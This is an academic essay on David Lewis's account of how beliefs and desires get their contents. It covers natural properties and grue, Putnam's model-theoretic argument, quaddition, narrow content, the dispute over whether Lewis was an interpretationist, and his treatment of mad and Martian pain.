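The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for a puzzle about induction. In one version, a thing is grue if it is green and first examined before the year 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and so also grue. Suppose Karl has seen many emeralds and says "All emeralds are green." We would credit him with believing that they are all green, not that they are all grue, which implies that any emerald not examined before 2100 is blue. Yet his evidence and his remark are the same whichever belief we credit him with. Lewis explains our preference by a difference between being green and being grue, not by anything about Karl.

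### How natural a property is

For Lewis, a property is a class of things, including merely possible things. The property of being a donkey, for example, is the class of all actual and possible donkeys. Any class is a property, however unrelated its members, so one property belongs only to the Moon and to donkeys born on a Tuesday. Any two things therefore share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, whether they are perfect duplicates or nothing alike, so counting shared properties can't measure how similar they are.

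Lewis adds that a small minority of properties are natural. Things that share a natural property really resemble each other, and natural properties give things their causal powers. He expects physics to discover the perfectly natural ones, such as mass and charge. The distinction is meant to be objective, so it would hold even if nobody had ever drawn it. The philosopher David Armstrong believed in universals, entities wholly present in each thing that has them, so that two electrons would literally have something in common. Lewis thought the distinction could rest on universals, or it could be a basic, unexplained fact that some classes are natural.

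Most of the properties Karl thinks about are natural only to some degree. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), Lewis ranks the class of silver things above the class of metal things, followed by the green things and then the grue things. All four rank far above the countless classes with nothing to unify them. A property's rank depends on the "chains of definability" that connect it to the perfectly natural properties. These chains are long for cats, pencils and puddles, and much longer for classes nobody would think of.

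Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, measures how natural a property is by the length of its shortest definition in a particular language. That language has only predicates for perfectly natural properties and logical words such as "and", "or" and "not". The length is the property's degree, and a lower degree means a more natural property. Counting the logical connectives gives a rough measure of length. If positive charge and a mass of one kilogram are both perfectly natural, each scores 0 and having both scores 1. In a letter that Wolfgang Schwarz quotes in *Lewis on magnetism*, Lewis accepted the idea but said he had no theory of what makes a definition simple.

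Nobody can write out a definition of green in the vocabulary of physics, but we can still compare how natural green and grue are. Suppose the shortest definitions of green, blue, and being first examined before 2100 have *g*, *b*, and *e* connectives. The obvious definition of grue is "green and first examined before 2100, or blue and not first examined before 2100". It uses the definitions of green and blue once each, the date condition twice, and four connectives of its own, so its length is *g* + *b* + 2*e* + 4. Unless grue has a shorter definition that nobody has noticed, it is at least four steps less natural than green.

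This comparison depends on the starting vocabulary. Goodman pointed out that someone could begin with "grue" and its mirror image "bleen", which applies to things that are blue and first examined before 2100, or green and not first examined before then. They would define green as "grue and first examined before 2100, or bleen and not", which also takes four connectives. Green has a shorter definition than grue only if the starting predicates are already fixed, and for Lewis the perfectly natural properties fix them.

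Things can be more or less natural too. Lewis compares his cat, Bruce, with the cat-shaped chunk of matter that is always a few steps behind Bruce. The density of matter and the mix of chemical elements change abruptly where Bruce ends. The chunk, which might be air at one moment and partly sofa at the next, has no such boundary. Bruce is also the source of many effects, and the chunk is not. Lewis concludes that Bruce is much more eligible, meaning more suitable for someone to refer to or think about.

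### Putnam's argument and Lewis's reply

Lewis first used eligibility to answer an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Suppose a detective says that one person committed a series of murders, and names that person Jack the Ripper. The name then refers to whoever committed them, if anyone did. This works because "murder" and the detective's other words already refer to something. Global descriptivism is Lewis's name for the view that all our words get their reference this way at once, from the whole body of theory in which we use them. Lewis reconstructs Putnam's argument as follows.

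1. Our words refer to whatever would make our total theory of the world true.
2. Almost any world contains the materials to make almost any theory true, if we are free to choose what the words refer to.
3. So if inquiry one day produced an ideal theory, it could hardly be false, whatever the world was like.
4. We cannot escape by adding a further constraint on reference, because we would have to state it in words, and those words would become part of the theory.

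If words can refer to anything we choose, any consistent theory can be made true in a world with enough things in it. For example, a theory might say that there are unicorns and that all unicorns are silver. In a world containing a sparrow, a shoe and Bruce, both claims are true if "unicorn" applies to the sparrow and the shoe, and "silver" applies to all three things.

Lewis finds the conclusion incredible, because people could surely investigate as well as possible and still be wrong about the world. He therefore takes the argument to refute global descriptivism, and infers that some further constraint on reference exists before he says what it is.

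Lewis proposes that words should refer to things and classes that are natural enough. Putnam's argument about further constraints is meant to block this proposal. Suppose "unicorn" is assigned the class of the sparrow and the shoe, and we add the sentence "Unicorns form a natural class" to the theory. Putnam can let "natural class" apply to that class, and the enlarged theory is still true. Lewis replies that the constraint requires the class assigned to "unicorn" to be natural, which this one isn't, rather than requiring the added sentence to be true. Stalnaker makes the same point by saying that the speaker does not have to believe the constraint, because it belongs to a theorist's account of how speakers are related to the things they talk about.

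A skeptic may ask how the theorist's own words get their reference, and then ask the same about every answer. Lewis grants that the skeptic can go on forever, since each answer consists of more words. But the theorist's account may still be true, and its words may refer to the right things because of the constraint it describes.

Lewis traces the paradox to an assumption he quotes from Putnam, that "we interpret our languages or nothing does". If constraints on reference held only because we stipulated them, we would need words that already referred to something in order to stipulate them, and reference could never start. So our intentions cannot be what makes reference determinate. Reference also depends partly on the things there are to refer to. The silver things form a better class than the sparrow and the shoe, regardless of what we decide.

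The reply establishes that a constraint of this form would escape Putnam's argument, but it does less to show that naturalness is the right constraint. Many philosophers would choose a causal one, on which "cat" refers to cats partly because cats cause people to use the word. Lewis preferred to build causal facts into the descriptions that speakers associate with words. He added that a causal theorist would need natural properties anyway, because Lewis's own analysis of causation relies on them. He did not expect naturalness to remove all indeterminacy. He thought that in Quine's "gavagai" example, rabbit parts and rabbit stages are only slightly less eligible than rabbits.

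### Natural meanings and natural thoughts

Many philosophers have drawn a theory of word meaning from this reply. On this theory, known as reference magnetism, a word means whatever best balances fit with how people use the word against naturalness. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, illustrates an odd consequence. Suppose someone introduces "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. Members of the administration form a much more natural class by themselves, so "poiu" might turn out to mean only them, without any of its users knowing.

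Lewis makes a different claim about thought, that an interpreter should presume Karl's beliefs and desires have fairly natural contents. Someone could accept this and still hold that "poiu" means exactly what its inventor said it means, since the inventor plainly had the odd category in mind. Lewis says that Putnam's problem leaves out thought and treats language as a store of theory instead of a shared practice. He turns to thought because he expects the same trouble there. His argument from swapping equivalent worlds shows that the causal roles of Karl's beliefs and desires do not come close to fixing their contents.

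Lewis applies the claim to a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Quaddition gives the same answers as addition unless one of the numbers exceeds some bound, in which case the answer is 5. Suppose Karl is doing sums, and the bound is higher than any number he will meet. The puzzle is what makes it true that he intends to add rather than quadd. Any instruction in his head, such as "carry on in the usual way", could be read as an instruction to quadd. His dispositions may not decide it either, because if we gave him enormous numbers, he might give up and say the problems were too hard.

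Lewis defends the naive answer, that adding is going on in the same way and quadding isn't. Quadding takes an extra "or" to specify, which makes it less natural and therefore a less eligible thing to intend. Karl could still intend to quadd, for example if he decided to tease the philosophers and told himself that he would quadd from tomorrow. An interpretation on which he intends to add would then fit his states badly. But he counts as quadding only if he does something of this kind, and can otherwise count as adding by default.

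Desires work the same way. Suppose Karl wants a long life. His behavior might fit just as well with a desire to live long unless he was born on a Monday, and in that case to live for an even number of weeks. The second desire is gerrymandered, and nothing Karl has done gives us a reason to attribute it to him.

The presumption of natural contents is one of three that Elliott finds in Lewis's principles of humanity.

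- Some basic desires are unintelligible. Lewis's example is a craving for a saucer of mud, wanted for its own sake.
- Some hypotheses are too implausible for a person to start out believing them, before any evidence comes in.
- Some contents are too gerrymandered for anyone to believe or desire them without special reason.

Each presumption rules out different misinterpretations. Suppose Mary orders mushroom soup. We could interpret her as wanting a saucer of mud and believing that ordering soup is the way to get one. As Schwarz points out, mud is hardly less natural than mushroom soup, so only the limit on basic desires counts against this reading. The swapped interpretation of Karl and the box has him expect and prefer horrors that he will never see. The limits on prior plausibility and on basic desires both count against it, but it is not obvious that naturalness does. Naturalness matters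 most in cases such as grue emeralds and quaddition, where the interpretation groups things together in the wrong way.

### How much Lewis's theory depends on naturalness

Schwarz argues in *Against magnetism* that there is no evidence Lewis ever endorsed reference magnetism. Since Lewis derives the meanings of sentences from conventions, and conventions from speakers' attitudes, naturalness can affect the meaning of "green" only by first affecting what speakers believe and want. Janssen-Lauret and MacBride (2019) disagree in *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism*. They cite Lewis's letters as evidence that he meant what he wrote against Putnam, and they see his theory of reference as filling a gap, since conventions about whole sentences don't determine what individual words refer to.

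Schwarz replied that in both papers Lewis says he is meeting Putnam on Putnam's own terms. But Schwarz also presented the best evidence against his own reading, a 1993 footnote in which Lewis explains why "cat" refers to a cat and not to one of the many clumps of matter that almost coincide with it. Lewis says that some things are by nature more eligible to be referents, and that the more eligible candidate is the referent by default. The footnote makes it hard to believe that Lewis saw no connection between naturalness and the reference of words, though it leaves open whether the connection was direct. Both sides agree that he applied naturalness to thought, which is where it matters for Karl.

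Schwarz doubts that naturalness is needed even there. Mary might want soup that turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking, and believe that she has just received some. Anyone who understands what beliefs are already knows that people do not normally think this way about soup. Schwarz suggests that we could write such particular expectations into the theory of persons and drop the general principle about naturalness. He thinks any remaining indeterminacy would be tolerable, because the contents of our thoughts seem fairly definite but not perfectly so.

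Elliott likewise regards naturalness as inessential to Lewis's view and mostly a distraction. On his reading, fit with causal roles mostly determines the correct interpretation, and the principles of humanity serve mainly to break ties. He compares them to the choice of a temperature scale. The comparison suits the structure of the theory, but it can make the ties sound less important than they are. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the weather being described, but an interpretation on which Karl hopes that distant places are horrible seems to describe a different man.

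Brian Weatherson, in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, agrees with Schwarz that naturalness has no direct role in the meaning of words, but gives it a larger role in thought. He distinguishes two senses of "natural". A property is metaphysically natural if it makes the things that have it alike and figures in the basic laws. It is epistemically natural if people may reasonably generalize about it from observed cases without first having evidence that this is safe. People may generalize this way about colors, though colors are far from basic physics. Being an electron is basic, but someone would need to know that before generalizing from one electron to the rest.

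Weatherson argues that Karl's beliefs depend on the epistemic kind of naturalness. Lewis took the content of a belief to be a property that the believer ascribes to himself, such as living in a world where all emeralds are green. Everything in such a world has this property, including clouds and teaspoons, so sharing it does not make things alike. The same is true of living in a world where all emeralds are grue, so the two properties differ little in metaphysical naturalness. But Karl's experience makes it reasonable to believe that all emeralds are green and unreasonable to believe that they are all grue. We credit him with the belief about green because we presume that he is reasonable.

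This reading also protects Lewis from an earlier objection by Williams. One can construct a language in which every ordinary sentence is about some mathematical structure, the sentences we accept are true, and their meanings are very natural. If meaning were just use plus naturalness, we might all be speaking this language. Weatherson imagines that O'Leary says "The beer is in the fridge" and Daniels, who wants a beer, walks to the fridge. The walk makes sense if Daniels has learned where the beer is, but not if he has learned something about a mathematical structure.

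Weatherson's strongest argument against dropping naturalness altogether is about induction. If green had no advantage over its rivals, seeing a thousand green emeralds would support the prediction that the next one will be blue, or purple, as strongly as the prediction that it will be green, and nobody could learn anything from experience. So everyone needs epistemic naturalness, whatever they think about physics. This also makes trouble for Schwarz's list of particular expectations. The list could include that people don't expect emeralds to be grue, but there is a version of grue for every date and every pair of colors, so without a general principle the list would never end. Lewis's theory could probably survive without the further claim that physics determines which contents are natural.

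### Alternatives to a measure based on physics

The measure of naturalness based on length of definition assumes that ordinary things can be defined in terms of microphysics, and Williams thinks this is its weak point. He has no idea how to define shoes, string or sealing wax in those terms, and doubts that anyone else does. If ordinary things have no such definition, the measure gives them no score.

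One remedy is to count some properties from geology, biology and other sciences as perfectly natural too. Definitions would be shorter, but we would still need one for shoes. And if biological properties can be perfectly natural, psychological ones such as belief and desire may also qualify, in which case the theory would assume what it was supposed to explain.

Another remedy is to treat "more natural than" as basic, without defining it. But an interpretation assigns meanings to many words at once, and comparisons between single properties may not determine a ranking of whole interpretations. Williams illustrates this with an example of three words and three interpretations.

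| Word | Most natural meaning | Next | Least natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | A's | B's | C's |
| tree | B's | C's | A's |
| human | C's | A's | B's |

A does better than B on two of the three words, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two, so none of them is best overall. Lengths of definition avoid this problem because we can add them up.

Williams also considers measuring length from an ordinary language such as English. Then "shoe" would be as short as anything could be. But suppose French speakers use "vert" for a range of colors slightly closer to blue than the English "green". An English-based measure would pull the interpretation of "vert" toward green, and so get its meaning wrong. Meacham and Eddon (2015), in *No Work For a Theory of Universals*, take a more systematic approach. They start with the most promising of other philosophers' reworkings of Lewis's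 account of the laws of nature that need no perfectly natural properties, and propose a way to modify his other accounts to match, including his account of reference.

In later work, Williams looks for the source of eligibility in reasons and norms. On this approach, the correct interpretation of Karl is the one that makes him most responsive to his reasons, so that he believes what his evidence supports and does what he has good reason to do. Green is more eligible than grue because observing a thousand green emeralds is a good reason to expect another green one. The account needs no definition in terms of physics, and it is close to what Weatherson finds in Lewis. But it makes Karl's beliefs depend partly on facts about good reasons, so anyone who wants the physical facts to settle his beliefs must also explain how they settle what counts as a good reason.

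### Presuming natural contents in an unfamiliar mind

Lewis places the constraint in the content, "not the thinker, and not any channels between the two". It goes beyond Karl's behavior, since the interpretations it ranks agree about everything he would do. It does not concern his brain either, because a complete scan would not show which interpretation mentions more natural properties. Naturalness therefore cannot reveal a hidden difference between two subjects. If the same interpretations fit both subjects equally well, naturalness ranks those interpretations in the same order for each.

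For Lewis, being natural is part of what it takes to be the content of a thought, just as being simple and informative is part of what it takes to be a law of nature on his account of laws. He denies that the presumption in favor of natural properties is a psychological discovery about people, or a guess that interpreters make without evidence. Either would require that thoughts already had contents, so that we could check whether those contents were natural. Lewis holds that without some such presumption, nothing would settle what the contents were. He would therefore say that it is a mistake to ask what justifies the presumption for a creature very unlike us, whose mind no one has studied.

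That answer covers only one of the three parts of the principle of humanity. If greenness is more natural than grueness, it is so for every creature. But an interpreter's sense of which basic desires are unintelligible comes from human life, and Elliott thinks Lewis would have allowed Martians to have different basic desires. A creature that ate mud, for example, might want a saucer of it. Whether the limits on prior plausibility apply to every creature depends on whether there is one reasonable way to learn from evidence or several.

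The answer is also weaker if naturalness is epistemic. Weatherson mentions the possibility, which goes back to Goodman, that a property is fit for generalization partly because humans generalize about it. The presumption would then favor thoughts like ours. Williams raises the same worry about eligibility based on English. He imagines the Ectoplasmians, who live among things we have no words for. It seems they could talk and think about their surroundings, but a standard based on our vocabulary would count against every correct interpretation of them.

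Naturalness is objective on Lewis's view, but an interpreter can still mistake the familiar for the natural. Suppose a creature sorts flowers into two piles that look random to us, and we later find that the flowers in one pile reflect ultraviolet light. Reflecting ultraviolet light is no less natural than being yellow, so the presumption favors the belief about ultraviolet light, even though we would have been slower to think of it. Interpreters of a neural network trained on a board game faced a similar difficulty when two rival descriptions of its internal features both seemed reasonable.

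Evidence can correct the interpreter when rival interpretations predict different behavior. If a creature consistently wrote 5 whenever the numbers passed a certain size, the interpreter would drop the presumption that it was adding. When rival interpretations agree about everything the creature would do in any circumstances, evidence cannot correct the interpreter, and the presumption alone decides between them. Someone who thinks that a creature could have grue-like beliefs throughout its life, with nothing in its behavior or brain to make them so, will regard the presumption as a guess that might be wrong. Lewis would reply that there is no such hidden fact for the interpreter to get wrong.

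## Interpreting the inner state rather than the person

Swapped worlds and grue emeralds concern which contents an interpreter should assign, but the interpreter must also settle what has those contents. In the 1974 paper, the interpreter assigns beliefs and desires to Karl himself, whereas in Lewis's later work they are assigned to a state inside Karl. The later version follows from a theory of mind Lewis had held since 1966, which also explains why he became unhappy with the earlier one.

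### Defining mental states by their roles

In *Reduction of Mind*, Lewis (1994) starts from folk psychology, the shared understanding of how people work that he had earlier called the general theory of persons. People know it roughly as they know the grammar of their language. They can tell whether an explanation of someone's conduct makes sense, but they can't write out the principles behind that judgment. Its predictions are easy to overlook because so many concern what won't happen. For example, it correctly predicts that hardly anyone will bury their shoes every morning before breakfast.

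Folk psychology associates each mental state with typical causes and effects. Injury typically causes pain, for example, and pain typically makes people wince and takes their minds off other things. Lewis takes "pain" to mean whatever state typically occupies this causal role, which he calls the pain role. The definition leaves open what the occupant is made of. It could be neural activity, currents on a silicon chip or the jangling of a great many beer cans. Scientists have to find out which, and their answer completes a short argument:

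- Pain is the state that typically occupies the pain role (from the meaning of "pain").
- A certain pattern of neural activity typically occupies the pain role (from neuroscience).
- So pain is that pattern of neural activity.

Lewis called this an identity theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Lewis*. Elliott and others call it analytic functionalism, because it makes the roles part of what the words mean. Lewis said in 1994 that he had no idea whether he was a functionalist. Some philosophers reserve that label for people who think "pain" names the general condition of having some state in the pain role, whereas Lewis thought it named the state that fills the role.

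Beliefs and desires make this kind of definition look circular, since the effects of each depend on the other. Lewis's remedy, which he credits mainly to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, is to define all the states at once. He imagines a folk psychology with only three names for mental states, L, M and N. To make the example concrete, suppose that it consists of these claims:

- Injury tends to cause L.
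- L tends to cause M.
- Light from a nearby medicine bottle tends to cause N.
- M and N together tend to make a hand close around the bottle.

We can guess that L is pain, M is a desire for relief and N is a belief that the medicine is within reach, but the definition doesn't need those words. We replace the names with variables and say that there are states X, Y and Z such that injury tends to cause X, X tends to cause Y, light from the bottle tends to cause Z, and Y and Z together tend to make the hand close. M is whatever state takes the place of Y. This defines M partly by its relations to L and N, but the whole definition mentions only injuries, light, bottles and hands.

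Like the 1974 principles, the definition requires a way to describe behavior without assuming a mind. If we say that Karl kicked the ball to his teammate, we assume that he had a purpose and that there was a team. We could give the angle of his knee and the speed of his foot, but ordinary people don't know such things, and the description would not fit an alien with a different body. Lewis suggests saying instead that Karl's body moved in such a way that, on flat ground in normal gravity, with a ball in front of him and a teammate some distance away, the ball would end up within the teammate's reach. Ordinary people could recognize this description as correct, and it could be equally true of a mindless machine with a foot.

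If no state fits a role perfectly, the name for that role belongs to a state that comes close enough. If two states fit, the name may be ambiguous, as "the moon of Mars" is. If nothing comes close, the name refers to nothing. Lewis compares this case to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off. He thinks it is indeterminate whether their term "dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen or to nothing.

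For Lewis, if no inner state came close to playing the role of a system of beliefs and desires, people would have no beliefs or desires, however sensibly they behaved. His six principles of 1974 don't have this consequence, because an interpretation could satisfy them all without corresponding to anything in Karl's head. Lewis was not worried that people would turn out to lack beliefs, since he thought folk psychology was in far better shape than the phlogiston theory.

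### What the interpreter interprets

In the 1994 paper, Lewis contrasts his view with that of a behaviorist, who holds that Karl's beliefs and desires are the ones that make the best sense of how he is disposed to behave and how those dispositions change with his surroundings. Lewis objects that this replaces inner states with patterns of disposition. He calls himself a robust realist, meaning he takes a system of beliefs and desires to be a real state inside a person that causes behavior. He keeps the behaviorist's standard but applies it to this state, whose content is whatever makes the best sense of the behavior it is apt to cause.

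For example, suppose that light from dark clouds tends to put Karl's brain into state S, and that S tends to make his hand lift an umbrella. The behaviorist asks which beliefs and desires would make it reasonable for Karl to lift umbrellas under dark clouds. Lewis asks which beliefs and desires S would have to be to make the lifting reasonable. In an ordinary case, both questions have the same answer.

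Lewis and the behaviorist differ when a state fails to have its typical effects. Lewis's resolute deceiver will behave, whatever happens, as if his beliefs and desires were different from what they are. An interpreter who makes the best sense of everything this man is disposed to do will credit him with the beliefs he pretends to have. Lewis's other example, a total and incurable paralytic with a rich mental life, has no dispositions to behave, so the behaviorist has nothing to interpret. Lewis can credit both with the beliefs their inner states typically amount to, and what is typical depends on others of their kind as well as on them.

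The behaviorist uses rationality to do without inner states, while Lewis uses it to define their contents. He doesn't require people to be very rational, since folk psychology already allows for overlooking options, reasoning badly and keeping conflicting opinions apart. Even if it described perfectly rational people, a state could still fit the role of a belief closely enough to count as one.

According to Elliott, Lewis thought of contents as labels for positions in a network of causes and effects. In a letter to Stalnaker, Lewis compared them with the numbers we use for temperatures. A pan at 90 degrees is hotter than one at 60, and the numbers help us reason about the pans, but there are no numbers in the metal. Likewise, we label S with the content that rain is coming because that label fits its causes and effects. The content is not what makes S move Karl's hand.

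The beliefs an interpretation assigns to someone's inner state don't always match what we ordinarily say the person believes. Suppose Karl has heard of a city only as "Londres" and believes it is pretty. The city is London, so we can truly say that he believes London is pretty. If the name had reached him as a name for Bristol, we would say that he believes Bristol is pretty, even if his brain were exactly the same. In the 1983 postscripts, Lewis says that the interpretation should assign the same belief in both cases, namely that the city he has heard of as "Londres" is pretty. Philosophers call this narrow content, because it doesn't depend on which outside things the thinker is in contact with.

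Margolis and Laurence (2002), in *Lewis's Strawman*, doubt that such cases require a shared content. The two Karls may share only a disposition to have each other's beliefs if they were in each other's surroundings. That would explain why they behave alike, but it is less convincing as a description of what they think, since both would correctly agree that they had heard of a pretty city called "Londres".

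### The dispute over Lewis's interpretationism

Many philosophers treat Lewis as a founder of interpretationism. Hattiangadi and Stefansson list the 1974 paper with works by Davidson and Dennett as a classic statement of the view. Elliott finds similar readings in Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, in Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, and in an earlier paper by Hattiangadi. On these readings, Charity and Rationalization rank interpretations of Karl directly, and the highest-ranked one is correct by definition, so Karl's evidence and behavior alone determine what he believes.

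Elliott calls this a myth, relying mainly on what Lewis wrote elsewhere. In a 1991 letter, Lewis described the 1974 paper as "too behaviouristic". In *Reduction of Mind*, he advised reading it with caution because, he said, he had conceded too much common ground to Davidson. Even in 1974, he warned the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker in a letter that some forms of functionalism would handle the case of a brain removed from its body no better than behaviorism does. Elliott concludes that the 1974 principles were only a framing device that presents parts of folk psychology as instructions to an interpreter, and that Lewis did not mean them to define Karl's attitudes directly.

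This evidence shows that Lewis did not believe, and may never have believed, that Karl's evidence and behavior alone determine his beliefs. But it doesn't show that readers of the 1974 paper misread it. The paper's method for finding Karl's attitudes ignores his inner workings, and Lewis would hardly have called the paper too behavioristic if only its readers had been at fault. Elliott allows that one can reasonably read the paper as saying that evidence and behavior are enough.

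The 1983 postscripts contain evidence against both sides. Lewis wrote there that a person counts as believing himself a fool if and only if the best scheme for interpreting his kind gives him that belief. Apart from the reference to a kind, this is almost exactly the definition of interpretationism. But the scheme Lewis meant takes a person's total physical state at a moment and returns his attitudes, and he thought it should do this by identifying attitudes with physical states, or parts of them. So the best interpretation determines what Karl believes by interpreting what is inside him.

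Some of the disagreement comes from the word "interpretationist". Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, use "Interpretivist" for a consensus Dennett described, that strictly speaking there are no beliefs or desires, although in practice we can't do without talking about them. Lewis rejected this, since he thought beliefs were as real as the brain states that occupy their role. Elliott accepts that Lewis is an interpretationist if the word covers any theory on which standards of rationality help define the attitudes, but he thinks this is only another way of calling Lewis an analytic functionalist. But a functionalist could leave out rationality and say that causal links between words in the head and things in the world determine what a belief is about. Lewis describes his opponent's view in very similar terms in the 1994 paper.

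### Maps, sentences and the whole system

Lewis calls that opponent Strawman. Strawman thinks it is part of folk psychology that people have a language of thought, a system of words in the head that combine into sentences. A sentence is a belief if it is in the "belief box", a metaphor for the causal role of beliefs. Each word refers to whatever it has the right causal connection with. If one word is connected this way to the property of being French and another to a man named André, a sentence that combines them can be the belief that André is French. Lewis admits that probably nobody holds exactly this view, but he thinks many philosophers come close.

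Lewis requires much less of the inner state. He takes content to belong to the entire system of beliefs and desires, which may or may not divide into parts with their own contents. In a 1986 letter that Elliott quotes, Lewis says the system no doubt splits up somehow, but folk psychology gives no good guidance on how.

Lewis illustrates the alternatives with Collingwood and Fitzroy, two suburbs of Melbourne. If a sheet of paper is covered with writing, we may be able to tear off a scrap that says only that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy. We can't do this with a map, because any scrap that shows Collingwood east of Fitzroy will also show that they share a border, and something about their sizes and shapes. A hologram is even less like writing, because a fragment of it still shows most of the scene, only less clearly.

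If Karl's brain represents the world as a map does, Lewis says, "beliefs" is a "bogus plural". Karl has beliefs the way people have the blues or the mumps, and there is no such thing as one blue. We could still use "one belief" for anything that is true according to Karl's map, but we could not treat it as a separate state with its own causes and effects. If we said that Karl turned left because he believed that Collingwood was east of Fitzroy, we could only mean that he did so because of a whole system of beliefs according to which, among many other things, Collingwood was east of Fitzroy.

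Stalnaker agrees that folk psychology leaves the form of mental representation open, but he denies that the plural "beliefs" is bogus. On his view, it refers to what Karl believes, and one map can make it true that Karl believes many things. Stalnaker also answers the common worry that if we treat the system as a whole, changing any belief might change all the others. If we swap Collingwood and Fitzroy on a map, we change only a few of the things that are true according to it.

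Margolis and Laurence defend the view that beliefs are separate and sentence-like. They point out that sentences express thoughts, so if the sentence "San Francisco is north of Los Angeles" expresses exactly one fact, someone who understands it presumably has a thought with exactly that content. They also doubt that maps can represent everything people believe. It is hard to see what feature of a map could represent that sugar would dissolve if someone put it in this coffee, or that it would be wrong to say that either determinism is false or nobody has free will.

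These are good objections to the claim that beliefs are literally maps. They count less against Lewis, who used maps mainly to show that people can know what beliefs are without assuming they are sentences. He allowed that beliefs might be sentences. Elliott quotes a letter in which Lewis calls the idea of inner representations "plausible, not unfounded, neurophysiological speculation".

Margolis and Laurence reply that this is all Strawman needs. Lewis leaves it to scientists to discover what occupies the belief role, and they might discover sentences in the head. Lewis had objected that if Strawman gives up folk psychology for cognitive science, he can no longer use our judgments about imaginary cases as evidence about belief, because those judgments come from folk psychology. Margolis and Laurence answer that Strawman doesn't have to give it up. Folk psychology may leave the matter open,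 and it has absorbed scientific ideas before, such as Freud's theory of repression. They seem right, and Lewis's theory could accommodate the discovery of sentences in the head.

A disagreement would remain about where contents come from. Strawman starts with the words and builds up the meanings of the sentences, while Lewis starts with the role of the whole system, partly because nobody has explained what connects a word in the head with the right thing outside it. For words in a public language, we can appeal partly to what speakers believe and intend, but an explanation of belief itself can't do that. Stalnaker agrees with Lewis, and thinks that even if there are sentences in the head, we should expect to explain their contents by their place in the larger system. Margolis and Laurence object that Lewis's argument shows at most that a state must meet some standard of rationality to count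 as a belief, not that rationality determines what the belief is about.

### What finer structure could add to fit

Separate beliefs would give the principles of fit more facts to use. Suppose Karl shuts a window, believing both that rain is coming in and that the neighbors are shouting, and that either belief would have been enough to make him shut it. If the beliefs are separate states, only one of them may have caused the movement, whereas if they are aspects of one map, nothing smaller than the map caused it. Karl's outward behavior might be the same in either case.

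Detail about Karl's inner state might also help an interpreter reject the swapped interpretation of Karl and the box, on which he expects the unseen parts of the world to be horrible and prefers them that way. Suppose a component of his brain, N, becomes active when he sees an ordinary room and is also part of the state that represents the unseen parts of the world. The sensible interpretation takes N to stand for being normal in both cases. The swapped one must take N to stand for being normal when Karl thinks about things he observes, and for being horrible when he thinks about things he doesn't. The principles of fit allow this, since N's causes and effects are the same on either interpretation. But N would then stand for something very like grue, and Lewis's presumption in favor of natural contents counts against that.

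Without parts like N, it is harder to see what the presumption applies to. Stalnaker makes a version of this point. Lewis first used naturalness to restrict what a theory's words could refer to, but an interpreter who has only a pattern of behavior has no words to restrict. Stalnaker considers requiring instead that some theory with natural enough predicates could express a total state of belief. He doubts that this would solve the problem, because the perverse combinations of beliefs and desires seem to meet this requirement.

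Lewis's answer requires no inner words. He applied the presumption to the property that a believer ascribes to himself, which he said must not be too far from the natural ones. Even if Karl's odd opinions about distant places pass this test under the swapped interpretation, the limits on prior plausibility and on basic desires still count against it. So if those limits hold for the creature in question, Lewis didn't need finer structure to exclude the swapped interpretation.

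## Madmen, Martians and the kind a creature belongs to

Lewis defined pain as the state that typically occupies the pain role, so he had to say which creatures it must be typical for. He did so in *Mad Pain and Martian Pain* (1980, reprinted with a postscript in 1983), which starts from two imaginary characters, a madman and a Martian.

The madman is a human being who feels pain as we do, but his pain has strange causes and effects. It is caused by moderate exercise on an empty stomach, not by cuts and burns. It helps him concentrate on mathematics and distracts him from everything else. Intense pain makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, but he never groans or writhes. He has no wish to prevent or stop the pain.

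The Martian's pain has all the usual causes and effects. If you pinch him, it hurts, and he tries to make you let go. But he has no neurons. His mind works by moving fluid around his body, and his pain is the inflation of cavities in his feet.

Lewis thought that both characters were possible and that both were in pain. Two simple theories of pain can each account for only one of them. A simple identity theory holds that pain is one physical state, such as the firing of C-fibers, a kind of nerve fiber that philosophers use as a placeholder for whatever neuroscientists eventually find. This works for the madman, provided that his C-fibers fire when he runs before breakfast. But the Martian has no C-fibers, so the theory implies that he never feels pain, however he behaves.

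A simple role theory holds that a creature is in pain when it is in a state that has the causes and effects of pain in that creature. The Martian's inflated cavities meet this condition, but the madman's firing C-fibers do not, because in him they do nothing that pain normally does.

Lewis combined the two theories. A state is pain for a population if, with few exceptions, it has the causes and effects of pain whenever a member is in it. So C-fiber firing is pain for humans, and cavity inflation is pain for Martians. An individual is in pain if he is in the state that is pain for the population appropriate to him. The madman is in pain because his C-fibers are firing and C-fiber firing is pain for humans, whatever it does in him.

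Elliott, in *Of Mice and Madmen*, points out that "with few exceptions" is ambiguous. It could mean that almost everyone in pain winces, flinches, says "ouch" and does everything else on the list, which requires more uniformity than people show. It could also mean that everyone in pain does almost everything on the list, which rules out the madman. Elliott combines the two readings, so that almost everyone in pain does almost everything on the list.

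Elliott also distinguishes between predicting behavior from pain and inferring pain from behavior. If a Spartan nearly always hides his pain and cries out only when he is in pain, we can reliably infer pain from his cries but can't predict a cry from his pain. The reverse is true of an actor who cries out whenever he is hurt but also often fakes injuries. Lewis's definition covers only the step from pain to behavior. Since we also infer what people feel from what they do, Elliott thinks the state we identify with pain should make both kinds of inference reliable for most of the population.

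### The appropriate population

Lewis gives four considerations that bear on which population is appropriate for an individual X:

- It is the human population, since "pain" is our word.
- X belongs to it.
- X is not exceptional in it.
- It is a natural kind, such as a species.

For an ordinary human being, all four criteria pick out humanity. They conflict in the other cases, and there Lewis chose the population that gave the answer he found intuitive. The table includes a mad Martian, the inflation of whose foot cavities has odd causes and effects.

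| X | Population chosen | Human? | Includes X? | X typical of it? | Natural kind? | X is in pain when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human | Humans | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | C-fibers fire |
| Martian | Martians | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Foot cavities inflate |
| Madman | Humans | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | C-fibers fire |
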